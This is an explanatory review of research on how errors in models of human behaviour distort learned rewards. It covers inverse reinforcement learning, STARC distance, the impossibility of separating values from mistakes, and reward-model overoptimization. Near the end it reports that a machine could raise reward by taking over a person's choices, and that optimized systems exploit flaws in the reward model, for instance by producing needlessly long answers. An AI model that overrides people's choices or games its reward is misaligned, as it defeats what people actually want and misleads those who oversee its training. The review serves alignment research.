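In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) study the same problem with almost no restriction on what the person might want. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour over many steps, and they assume that the learner has unlimited data. A human model counts as robust to an error if the learner still infers a reward function equivalent to the true one. Two reward functions are equivalent in their looser sense if they have the same best policies, and in their stricter sense if they rank all policies in the same order.

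This test gives only a yes or a no, so a trivial mistake and a disastrous one both count as failures. Skalse and Abate (2024) instead measure the distance between the inferred reward and the true one. A human model is robust to an error, up to some tolerance, if the inferred reward lies within that tolerance of the true reward, whatever the true reward is. The inferred reward must also lie within the tolerance when the model is exactly right, and the model must be able to explain any behaviour the person could produce.

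To compare two reward functions, the distance, called STARC, removes every part of each that has no effect on how policies rank, rescales what is left to a standard size, and takes half the straight-line distance between the two results. For a single choice, the only part to remove is the average. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for three options are at distance 0 from rewards of 102, 101 and 100, because the order of the options and the relative gaps between them are the same. They are at distance 1 from rewards of 0, 1 and 2, which reverse the order, and at distance 0.5 from rewards of 2, 0 and 1, which swap only the second and third options.

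Skalse and Abate prefer STARC because it tracks regret. If someone improves a policy according to the wrong reward function, the most they can lose under the true one, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two fixed multiples of the STARC distance. A large distance therefore means that some change that is an improvement under the wrong reward function would do real harm.

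They then describe exactly which errors the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates. The person must behave exactly like a Boltzmann-rational person whose reward function is within the tolerance of the true one, so the bias must look like a small change in what the person wants. In the medical example, the model would tolerate a weakness for confident answers worth half a unit, because people would still behave as if A were better. It would not tolerate one worth 1.5 units, because people would then behave as if B were better.

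Three further results show how easily an error can fall outside this range. First, Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous human model is robust to every error that changes the person's behaviour only slightly. A model is continuous if a tiny change in reward produces only a tiny change in behaviour, as is true of the Boltzmann-rational model. Suppose a person values A at 0.01 and B at −0.01. With β = 1, they pick A 50.5% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.5% of the time. A bias of one percentage point can therefore make the first person look like the second, in which case the inferred order is the reverse of the true one and the STARC distance is 1.

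The person in this example barely cares either way, and Skalse and Abate agree that the example isn't very worrying by itself. But they show that ruling out tiny rewards doesn't remove the problem, since rewards of 100.01 and 99.99 are large but lead to exactly the same near-even choices. It would help more if the learner knew that the rewards of A and B differed by at least one unit. People who preferred A would then pick it at least 73% of the time, and people who preferred B would pick A at most 27% of the time, so only a bias of 46 percentage points or more could make the learner confuse the two groups. The theorem is therefore mostly a warning about weak preferences, and an error about a weak preference usually does little harm.

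The result about discounting is harder to dismiss. For any human model that discounts at a constant rate per step, Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a STARC distance of 0.5, which they consider very large. This happens because rewards at different times can cancel. For example, a loan might pay 950 now and cost 1,000 at the next step. At a discount factor of 0.95, the loan is worth nothing, since 0.95 × 1,000 is 950. A person with that factor behaves the same way whether or not the loan is part of their reward function, so the loan can't be inferred from their behaviour. At a factor of 0.94, the same loan is worth 10. If both amounts were a hundred times larger, the loan would still be worth nothing at 0.95, but it would be worth 1,000 at 0.94.

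If the learner and the person discount differently, at least one of their discount factors must differ from the one we use to judge the outcome. Some pair of rewards then has no effect at one factor but does at the other, and these rewards can be arbitrarily large. The opening example avoided this problem because its only unknown was V, so a shift of 0.01 in the discount factor could only move the bound from 18.6 to 16.7.

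The third result applies the same reasoning to beliefs about how the world works. In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent moves around a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any movement to the right and −1 for any movement to the left. Another gives −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery grid, trying to go right gives an average reward of 1 under either function, so people with these two rewards behave identically. On a grid with good grip, where nobody moves diagonally, the two functions are exact opposites. A learner that is wrong about the grip can therefore infer the opposite of what the person wants. As with discounting,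 Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the assumed dynamics, however slight, is enough to make such a mistake possible.

Using the wrong value for β is a common error, but it is harmless if β is the same everywhere. It then only rescales the inferred rewards, so the STARC distance is zero. If β varies, the inferred rewards can be wrong. For example, someone who chooses carefully at work and carelessly at home would appear to care less about everything at home.

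### Why the two sets of results disagree

The theorems don't contradict each other. Hong and colleagues also prove a worst-case theorem, which is about as negative as anything in Skalse and Abate, but the two analyses then rely on different assumptions.

The size of the error in the inferred reward depends partly on the distance used to measure it. If a person is nearly indifferent and the learner gets their preference backwards, the error is negligible by the straight-line distance that Hong and colleagues use, but the largest possible by STARC. Skalse and Abate object to the straight-line distance for this reason.

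STARC compares policies in one environment, with fixed dynamics and a fixed discount factor, so Hong and colleagues' worry about unforeseen environments still applies. The two reward functions from the slippery grid are at distance zero on that grid but at the maximum distance on the grid with good grip. A small STARC distance in one environment therefore doesn't show that a reward function is safe to use in another.

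How freely the reward function can vary probably matters more. Skalse and Abate's results on discounting and dynamics depend on large rewards that cancel, which can't arise when the learner estimates only one number. They accept that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but add that this is hard because the set must still contain what the person really wants. Hong and colleagues could be sure their set contained the true reward because they had written it themselves.

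Under Skalse and Abate's worst-case definition, a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to make a human model fail, even if it works for nearly all others. They suggest relaxing this by picking a set of reward functions that very probably includes the true one, such as all the fairly simple ones, and asking whether the human model is robust within that set. If it is, the learner will do well with the same high probability. Whether a model passes this test then depends on what human wants are likely to look like. Someone who thinks they are simple has reason to agree with Hong and colleagues. But many ordinary choices, such as whether to borrow, exercise, study or drink, involve a benefit at one time and a burden at another.

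Skalse and Abate make two more criticisms of the earlier paper. First, Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real problems. In the loan example, a whole family of reward functions fits equally well. Second, Hong and colleagues rely on strong log-concavity without settling whether it normally holds, and Skalse and Abate find the condition opaque. Hong and colleagues had already listed both points among their own limitations. They expect a weaker condition to be enough, and they warn that anyone who relies on their bound where strong log-concavity fails could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

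An RLHF reward model with billions of parameters has far more freedom than a single unknown number, so it is closer to Skalse and Abate's setting. But when a person rates a single chatbot answer, there is no delay to discount and no later steps to predict, so the two most damaging theorems don't apply. They start to matter when a system acts over many steps and has to infer what people want from their behavior over time. The success of single-answer RLHF is therefore weak evidence that the same crude human models will be good enough for long tasks.

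### Which errors do the most damage

The theorems say what can go wrong but not how often it does. Several experiments have compared different kinds of error directly.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known biases. These included being short-sighted, being optimistic, overestimating their control over events, weighing losses more heavily than gains, and caring only about the best moment of an experience. Simulation was necessary because nobody can check an inferred reward function against a real person's true one. The learner used exact Bayesian inference, so any failure came from the human model and not from a poor algorithm.

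When the learner assumed ordinary Boltzmann noise but the person had one of these biases, the results could be worse than if it had learned nothing. This can happen because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the true reward function, so it is high when the learner is confident in a wrong one. A learner that spreads its belief evenly over four possible reward functions has a loss of about 1.4, while one that is 99% sure of a wrong one has a loss of at least 4.6. One of the grid worlds shows the same error as the opening example, with distance in place of delay. A short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because the larger one is beyond their planning range. The learner assumes that the person considered both, and concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more.

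In the same experiments, the learner often did much better than with the Boltzmann assumption if it knew which kind of bias the person had, even when it had the strength of the bias wrong. It also did better when it modelled short-sightedness in the wrong way, for example by assuming steep discounting when the person planned only a few steps ahead. This suggests that leaving a bias out of the model is usually worse than describing it roughly. That seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's theorem that no error in the discount factor is safe, but the explanation is probably the one given above. In the small random worlds, Chan and colleagues had their learner choose among only 64 reward functions, none of which could include an enormous loan.

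They also found that biased people can be easier to learn from than rational ones, provided that the learner knows the bias exactly. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into the next lane similarly under all four reward functions tested, so the learner learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Observing that driver reduced the learner's uncertainty from four possible reward functions to roughly two. The obstacle is therefore the learner's ignorance of the bias rather than the bias itself.

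A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging caught their eye. They never noticed a cheaper, larger packet on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

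In the worst cases, the robot learns the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person dislikes lava, each square of it lowers their reward by one unit, and their only two paths cross five squares and six. They will usually take the five-square path. A robot that knows about both paths, and starts with even odds on whether the person likes or dislikes lava, becomes 73% sure that they dislike it after seeing them take the five-square path once. Now suppose the robot doesn't know about the six-square path, and wrongly believes that the person could have taken a path with one square or a path with none. To the robot, the person seems to have picked the path with the most lava. By the Boltzmann formula, the same observation now makes the robot 99.5% sure that the person likes lava.

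Freedman and colleagues tested several versions of this error in simulated grid worlds and measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. The median loss was zero for every version, so most of these errors did not change what the robot did. When the best path was open to the person and the robot's list of options was either too long or too short, the average loss was within 0.04 of zero, and a list that was too long helped slightly. When the best path was not open to the person and the robot also left out some paths that were, the person's choice can look like the worst one available. The average loss in that version was about 2.1, and the largest was 24.7.

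Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming that people had many options. They based this advice on tests with randomly generated lists of options, which they acknowledge are unrealistic. They also tested a more natural bias, in which the simulated person understood a goal as the place to end up and so considered only paths that ended there. The robot assumed the person had also considered stopping elsewhere, and this small misunderstanding was enough to make it infer a badly wrong reward.

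Comparisons largely avoid the problem, because the person chooses between two answers that the learner can also see. This may be one reason why RLHF has worked with such a crude human model. With demonstrations, corrections and everyday behaviour, the learner may not see the options the person was choosing between.

People may also change their behaviour because they know that a machine is learning from them. Suppose a robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is simply going somewhere is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a person who is trying to teach the robot would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot starts with even odds and sees someone take the pavement, it should become about 67% sure that the grass is forbidden if the person is just walking, and certain if the person is teaching.

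*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines which assumption is safer when a robot doesn't know whether a person is teaching it or simply doing the task. It proves that, in any task where the person and the robot share the same aim, mistaking a teacher for someone simply doing the task is never worse than the reverse. The proof combines two comparisons. First, a robot that assumes the person isn't teaching does at least as well with a teacher as with a non-teacher, because teachers adjust their behaviour to help a robot that makes that assumption. Second, when the person isn't teaching, that robot has the correct model, so a robot that expects teaching can't do better.

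They then tested this prediction on data from 60 people who had moved through small grids of coloured tiles, some of which were safe and some of which carried a penalty. Half had been told that someone else would learn from their route. The prediction held. Unexpectedly, the literal robot did slightly better even with the people who were trying to teach, although the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. The model of teaching was a good one by the standards of cognitive science, and it predicted the teachers' routes better than the literal model did.

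This seems to be partly because people differ. Only 70% of those asked to teach behaved more like the model of a teacher than that of an ordinary walker. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that modeled people as teachers fell to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. The mixture doesn't explain the whole gap, since 90% would still have beaten the literal robot. They also gave the robot a blended model that predicted the real teachers far better than either original model, but the robot's inferences did not improve.

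A small example shows how a model can predict people's actions better but infer their goals less accurately. Each person has one of two goals and takes one of three actions. Only people with the first goal ever take action 1, only people with the second ever take action 3, and both kinds sometimes take action 2. In a set of nine observations, one model assigns the recorded actions four times the probability that the other model does. Its advantage comes from predicting how often people take action 3, which doesn't help it infer their goals because action 3 already reveals the goal. Only action 2 is ambiguous, and there the other model assigns a higher probability to the second goal, which happens to be correct in two of the three cases. The probability of inferring all nine people's goals correctly is 12.5% with the better predictor and 14.8% with the worse one.

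## Why predicting people better does not separate their values from their mistakes

Milli and Dragan's blended model predicted people's routes far better than the simpler models did, but it did not improve the robot's inferences about their goals. This was one small experiment, so the result could be a fluke. But Paul Christiano argues that even perfect predictions of people's behavior would not be enough for a machine to infer their goals.

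### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a lookup table that lists what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The machine has nothing left to learn about the person's behaviour, but it still has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem, because real machines have neither the table nor the computing power, but he thinks it is still wide open.

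His argument has three premises:

1. A machine that predicts a person perfectly and acts on its predictions does what the person would have done, mistakes included.
2. To do better than the person, the machine must sometimes act differently, so it needs to know which of the person's actions were mistakes.
3. Two accounts that disagree about which actions were mistakes can both reproduce the table perfectly, so accuracy cannot decide between them.

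Better prediction alone will therefore not show a machine how to serve people better than they serve themselves. The table also covers what a person would do after a month of thought, and the machine could imitate that instead of a hasty choice. But preferring the slower choice is itself a mild judgement about mistakes, so this does not avoid the second premise.

Machine learning normally improves a model by making it more accurate, but Christiano points out that accuracy is no guide to separating people's values from their mistakes. He writes that the assumption about how people err "isn't an afterthought". He doubts that cognitive science will supply that assumption, since it may well show that the question wasn't well defined. If there is a principled answer to what the human brain optimizes, he thinks it is most likely something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a machine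 to pursue on their behalf.

### One behaviour, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give a one-line proof of the third premise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour. A human model is a learner's guess at the planner.

Suppose the only choice Sam ever makes is between salad and cake, twice a day. He always picks salad at noon and cake at midnight. At least four explanations fit this behavior.

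| Account of Sam | Rewards at noon | Rewards at midnight | How Sam decides | What a machine maximizing his reward would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | salad 1, cake 0 | salad 0, cake 1 | picks the higher reward | salad, then cake |
| Anti-rational | salad −1, cake 0 | salad 0, cake −1 | picks the lower reward | cake, then salad |
| Indifferent | both 0 | both 0 | follows a fixed routine | anything |
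| Weak-willed | salad 1, cake 0 | salad 1, cake 0 | picks the higher reward at noon and the lower at midnight | salad both times |

All four predict Sam perfectly, and watching him for longer would not help. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces the behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that no description of what is the case settles what ought to be.

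This ambiguity is worse than the one on the slippery grid. There, a learner could tell the two reward functions apart by watching the same person on a grid with good grip. When the planner is unknown, watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because the planner's output might not depend on the reward in any of them.

The possible loss is large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem showing that whatever a machine does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible. Suppose a machine chooses once between salad and another option, with rewards from −1 to 1. If it always serves salad, it could lose 2 units, because salad might be worth −1 and the other option 1. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other policy guarantees less.

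### Why simplicity does not settle it

Most people would reject the anti-rational Sam as contrived. Scientists do something similar when they choose the simplest theory that fits their data, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this rule can separate values from mistakes, measuring a theory's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

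One short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, turns any planner and reward function that fit a person's behaviour into a table of that behaviour. The table is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. A few more symbols turn the table into the indifferent account ("ignore the reward and follow the table") or the rational one ("whatever the table lists is worth 1 and everything else 0"). The anti-rational account takes only slightly more. All three are therefore almost as simple as the simplest possible explanation of anyone's behaviour.

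Even if a learner finds the right pair of planner and reward, simplicity barely distinguishes what a person wants from its exact opposite. Reversing the sign of every reward, and having the planner minimize instead of maximize, leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little length to the program. Program length does depend on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, meaning one in which the instructions above are short. They also argue that counting running time as well as length would not solve the problem.

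Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the right account is more complex than the bad ones. Their main reason is that the right account has to include how much each bias affects each choice. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. The rational account of a person contains no such detail, because it treats none of the person's choices as mistakes.

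One objection to the conjecture is that a person's behaviour is complicated too. If the brain really does combine wants with flawed reasoning, the shortest description of the behaviour may contain both. This is a fair criticism, since evidence that the right account is complex doesn't show that it is more complex than the behaviour. The objection also points out that a needless double negation makes any theory slightly longer, including in physics, where it causes physicists little trouble. This comparison seems weak. Adding a double negation to a physical theory leaves every prediction unchanged, so believing it does no harm. Adding one to an account of a person also leaves the predictions unchanged, but a machine that believed the result would do the opposite of what the person wants.

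### Learning the mistakes from data

Separating people's values from their mistakes requires some extra assumption. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much a machine could learn about people's biases with only modest assumptions. Their simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One planned perfectly. The other five gave in to nearby temptations, took long detours to avoid them, saw only a few steps ahead, underestimated their risk of slipping, or overestimated it. Each of the six also had a noisy version.

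Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner and tried two ways of training it. In the first, they provided the rewards for 7,000 of the grids. The network learned from those how the person planned, and they then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. This is like watching someone do tasks where their aim is obvious before guessing at their aim elsewhere. In the second, they provided no rewards but assumed that people are nearly rational. They first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the estimated rewards together to fit the behaviour.

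Shah and colleagues scored each method by the share of the available reward an agent would collect by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards. Across all twelve simulated people, the method with known rewards averaged 89.5% and the method that assumed near-rationality averaged 86.4%. The same network scored 79.7% when it assumed Boltzmann-rational people and 67.0% when it assumed perfectly rational ones.

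Learning the biases therefore helped, but the neural network was an imprecise planner. For the person who planned perfectly, an exact planning program scored 98.1%, against 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their averages look more even, with a loss of about 11 points and a gain of about 10 over the Boltzmann assumption. The exact program also assumed that everyone planned perfectly, and it averaged only 71.9% over all twelve people because it scored about 9% on two of the noisy ones.

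The results also include a direct test of Christiano's third premise. Shah and colleagues removed the assumption of near-rationality and let the network learn the planner and the rewards from scratch. They then moved the walls and tested how well each method predicted what people would do next. For the perfect planner, the network without the assumption predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the network with it. But acting on the rewards it had inferred obtained only 2.6% of the available reward, compared with 88.5% for the other network. The exact program had the lowest prediction accuracy, at 25.7%, but inferred the best rewards. Several actions were often equally good, which lowers the accuracy figures but doesn't explain why the best predictor learned so little about what people wanted.

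The simulated people were simple, and each had the same bias in every grid. Shah and colleagues call this consistency of bias a strong assumption, since real people probably have different biases for different tasks.

### Recognizing a goal in a failed plan

People can often tell what someone was trying to do even when the attempt fails. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a program that can do some of this. It models people as looking only a limited distance ahead, acting on the partial plan, and then planning again. The distance varies at random, and the search for a plan is noisy. The program keeps many guesses about the person's goal and current plan, and gives more weight to those that match each new action.

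One of their tests is a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors, and keys that each work only once. A short-sighted player may use a key on the nearest door and then find a second door with no key left. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up, shows how the Boltzmann-rational model infers the wrong goal for such a player. When the first door opens, the model lowers the probability that the player wants the gem behind it, because a player who wanted that gem should have collected the other keys first, and raises the probability of a different gem that is still within reach. Human observers recognize the true goal as soon as the first door opens, even though they know the player can no longer reach it.

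Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their program with eight people who judged ten recordings of play. The program's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with the people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann-rational model. When they tested it on recordings of five real people playing, its top guess three-quarters of the way through was right 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time in a game of spelling words with blocks. Alanqary and colleagues extended the model to allow for slips of the hand and confused goals, such as spelling "paer" for "pear". Its correlation with the judgements of 18 observers in the maze game was 0.87. On recordings where the player had merely slipped, it did slightly worse than models that allowed only for slips.

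These programs avoid the impossibility result because the researchers assumed that the player wanted one of three gems and that failures came from short-sighted planning and slips, which behaviour alone could not establish. Those assumptions are uncontroversial in a maze, but outside one, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge, the range of possible goals is easily infinite. Agreement with human observers also shows only that a program interprets behaviour as people do. That is good evidence that the program is right if the observers are reliable, but much weaker evidence otherwise.

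### How much has to be assumed

Despite their theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of the missing premises, which they call normative assumptions, will separate people's values from their mistakes when combined with enough data. The grid experiment offers some support, since assuming that people are nearly rational raised the average score from 2.6% to 86.4%.

Assuming that people are nearly rational excludes the anti-rational and indifferent accounts of Sam, but it also favours the rational account over the weak-willed one, because a person who never errs is as close to rational as possible. The more heavily a machine relies on this assumption, the fewer mistakes it can recognize. This matters little in tasks that people do well, but it matters a lot in saving for old age or running a city, where people's mistakes are bigger and the machine's help would be more valuable.

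A learner can infer more from a more specific assumption about how someone errs, as in the example of the short-sighted driver. Chan and colleagues give another example in which two rewards are near a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

What people say about their own mistakes is also behaviour that has to be interpreted. If Sam says every morning that he regrets the cake, that seems to favour the weak-willed account, but Christiano's table already includes everything Sam would say. To treat his regret as evidence for that account, a machine has to assume that he is a better judge of cake in the morning than at midnight. Most of us would accept that assumption about his reliability, but the table doesn't contain it.

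Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that such self-reports are stable enough to rely on. They cite a study by Slovic and Tversky of the Allais paradox, a set of bets in which many people's choices conflict with a standard axiom of rational choice. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change what people say they value. These are good reasons for caution about contested cases, but many mistakes are not contested. People who lock themselves out of the house will say they didn't mean to, whatever order the questions come in. Self-reports probably work well for such errors but poorly for the choices on which people most want advice.

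Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one holding could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want to win money and judge from the odds that she will, or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and judge from his confidence that he will. These two reward functions are exact opposites, yet both explain the call. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it computed the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. For a human Alice, we would first have to know which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob, and we would need the assumptions again to work that out.

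### Whether language models already know

People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of which describes people regretting, excusing and criticizing what they and others have done, so they may have absorbed the same assumptions without anyone stating them explicitly. Dragan expressed a version of this hope at the end of her 2023 talk, when she said that her own progress on human models had been slow and that she was excited about using large models' understanding of human behaviour.

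Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) makes a stronger claim, directed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI. MIRI had long argued that human values are so complex that it would be very hard to specify a function that scores outcomes as people would. Barnett replies that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, already came close, because anyone could describe an outcome, ask whether it was good, and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. He stresses that GPT-4 gives these judgements on request, which is more than having a hidden understanding of right and wrong.

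MIRI's researchers answer that they never doubted an advanced AI would understand human values, and that the hard part is making it care about them. Barnett grants that GPT-4's judgement doesn't show that it cares, but he maintains that MIRI used to consider both parts hard and that one of them now looks easier. This dispute is partly about what MIRI said in the past, and it matters less here than a second answer: judgement as good as an average person's may not be good enough for a system that optimizes much harder than people do. Barnett calls that standard unreasonable, and says that in its own early essays MIRI asked only for the judgements an ordinary person would make.

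Barnett's argument offers a partial answer to the goal inference problem. A language model that predicts people's verdicts on mistakes can correct any error that people would recognize once someone pointed it out. For example, it could hand Sam his keys as he leaves the house, which goes beyond copying what he does. But the model still imitates people. It copies their judgements about mistakes instead of their actions, so Christiano's argument applies to those judgements too. Where people are collectively wrong or divided about what counts as a mistake, predicting their verdicts better will reproduce the error or the division.

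Whether current models do even this much is an empirical question, and some recent work addresses it less directly than it seems to. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models, especially larger ones, are highly rational overall and more inclined to cooperate than people are. It measures how rationally the models themselves think and act, so a model could do very well on it and still mistake Sam's midnight cake for a considered preference. A direct test would show a model the behaviour of people with known goals and known biases, such as the simulated people in the grids, and check whether it recovers the goals. The test would also need unfamiliar biases, because a model that has read about procrastination may recognize it without being able to identify a mistake that nobody has described.

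### When the problem matters

These problems do not prevent anyone from building a machine that only has to perform as well as people. Christiano expects ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict people well and match experts, without a theory of human mistakes. He also thinks simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally. They can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies.

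The problem arises when a system is meant to make better decisions than the people it learns from, which Christiano considers part of the promise of AI. Greater speed or skill alone doesn't cause it. The one-legged robot controlled its joints better than people could, but they could still judge its backflips. A system needs an account of human error when it has to overrule people's judgement, for example to give the correct medical answer when they prefer a confident but wrong one.

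Such an account also gives a machine an incentive to interfere. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine with a person's reward function can always increase that reward by taking over the person's choices, if the person is not fully rational. If its account of the person's mistakes is wrong, it will override what the person really wants. Serving Sam salad at midnight helps him if he is weak-willed, but only annoys him if he likes cake. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their framework doesn't yet capture self-determination, so it gives even a machine with the right account no reason not to take over.

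## How optimization enlarges an error in the learned reward

An error in a learned reward does no harm until a system acts on it, and the harm depends on how strongly developers optimize the system for that reward. Light optimization for a slightly wrong reward usually improves the system, but heavy optimization can make it worse than it was before training.

### An example with three answers

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows this with a system that has three possible answers to a prompt. The base policy gives answer A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. Their true quality, the probability that the answer is acceptable, is 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The learned reward weights true quality at 60% and a spurious feature, such as a confident tone, at 40%. C has by far the most of this feature, so the learned rewards are 0.62 for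 A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C.

The worst answer therefore has the highest reward, though it is only 0.02 higher than A's. Tests on the base policy's own answers would hardly reveal the fault, because across those answers the learned reward has a correlation of 0.88 with true quality and is higher for the better of two different answers 92% of the time.

Under a KL penalty, the best policy again gives each answer a probability proportional to its base probability times e^(r/τ), where r is the learned reward and τ is the penalty weight. Lowering τ therefore increases optimization pressure. Gans gives the true quality before optimization and in the limit of strong optimization, and the values in between follow from the formula.

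| τ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | KL divergence from base | Mean learned reward | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no optimization | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.64 | 0.620 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.40 |

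Light optimization mostly moves probability from B to A, which the learned reward correctly ranks higher. Once B has no probability left, further optimization can raise the learned reward only by moving probability from A to C, which the learned reward wrongly ranks above A. Between τ = 0.03 and the limit, the learned reward rises by 0.02 while true quality falls by 0.46. A developer who watched only the learned reward would miss this overoptimization, because the learned reward rises throughout.

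Under heavy optimization, a small change in the reward can change the outcome. If true quality had a weight of 62% instead of 60%, A would score 0.634 and C 0.628, and true quality would rise to 0.9. At τ = 0.1, the two rewards lead to nearly the same mean quality, 0.83 for one and 0.82 for the other. A trial under light optimization is therefore poor evidence of what heavy optimization will do.

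### Errors that more data removes and errors that it doesn't

A learned reward might overrate C because too few of the training comparisons include it. Out of 1,000 comparisons between randomly drawn answers, only about 39 set C against a different answer. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these comparisons would typically misestimate C's score by about 0.3 units through chance alone. With 100,000 comparisons, this estimation error would typically be about 0.03 units. A reward model too small to reproduce the labels makes a similar error, which developers can reduce by training a larger model.

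The learned reward might also overrate C because raters really do favour its confident tone, while the human model assumes that every choice reflects quality. This human-model error is systematic, so it remains however much data the learner has.

Optimization enlarges both errors because it favours high scores whatever their cause. Among thousands of rare answers, some will score too high by chance, and a system optimized strongly enough will find them. The two errors have different remedies, so it matters which one an experiment measures. The best-known experiments on overoptimization measure estimation error.

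### Watching true value rise and fall

Tracking true quality through a whole training run would take a very large number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a model in place of human raters, treating the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher score as better. They used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized a language model against each one while tracking the gold score.

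They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the system drafts n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, which moves it a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the base policy. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell as optimization continued. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for two fitted numbers, the gold score followed

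$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here a measures how quickly true value rises at first, and b measures how strongly the reward model's errors later reduce it. On the best-of-n curve, true value peaks at a quarter of the KL divergence at which it falls back to its starting level, and on the reinforcement learning curve at about a seventh. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6, and it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10.

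Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked higher and later. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The experiments compared only two sizes of language model. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In these runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

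Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall. Suppose the learned reward is the true value plus independent noise, and the value and the noise follow bell curves with equal variance. Each extra unit of learned reward then brings half a unit of true value on average, so optimization is half as effective as it looks but never does harm. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model would keep rewarding length after it stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where optimized systems wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

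If that explanation is right, fresh comparisons should help, because they train the reward model on the new answers. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b·d·log k to the final gold score. They assume that a and b stay the same from round to round, and they did not test this. The new rounds would not reduce the part of the loss that comes from ordinary noise.

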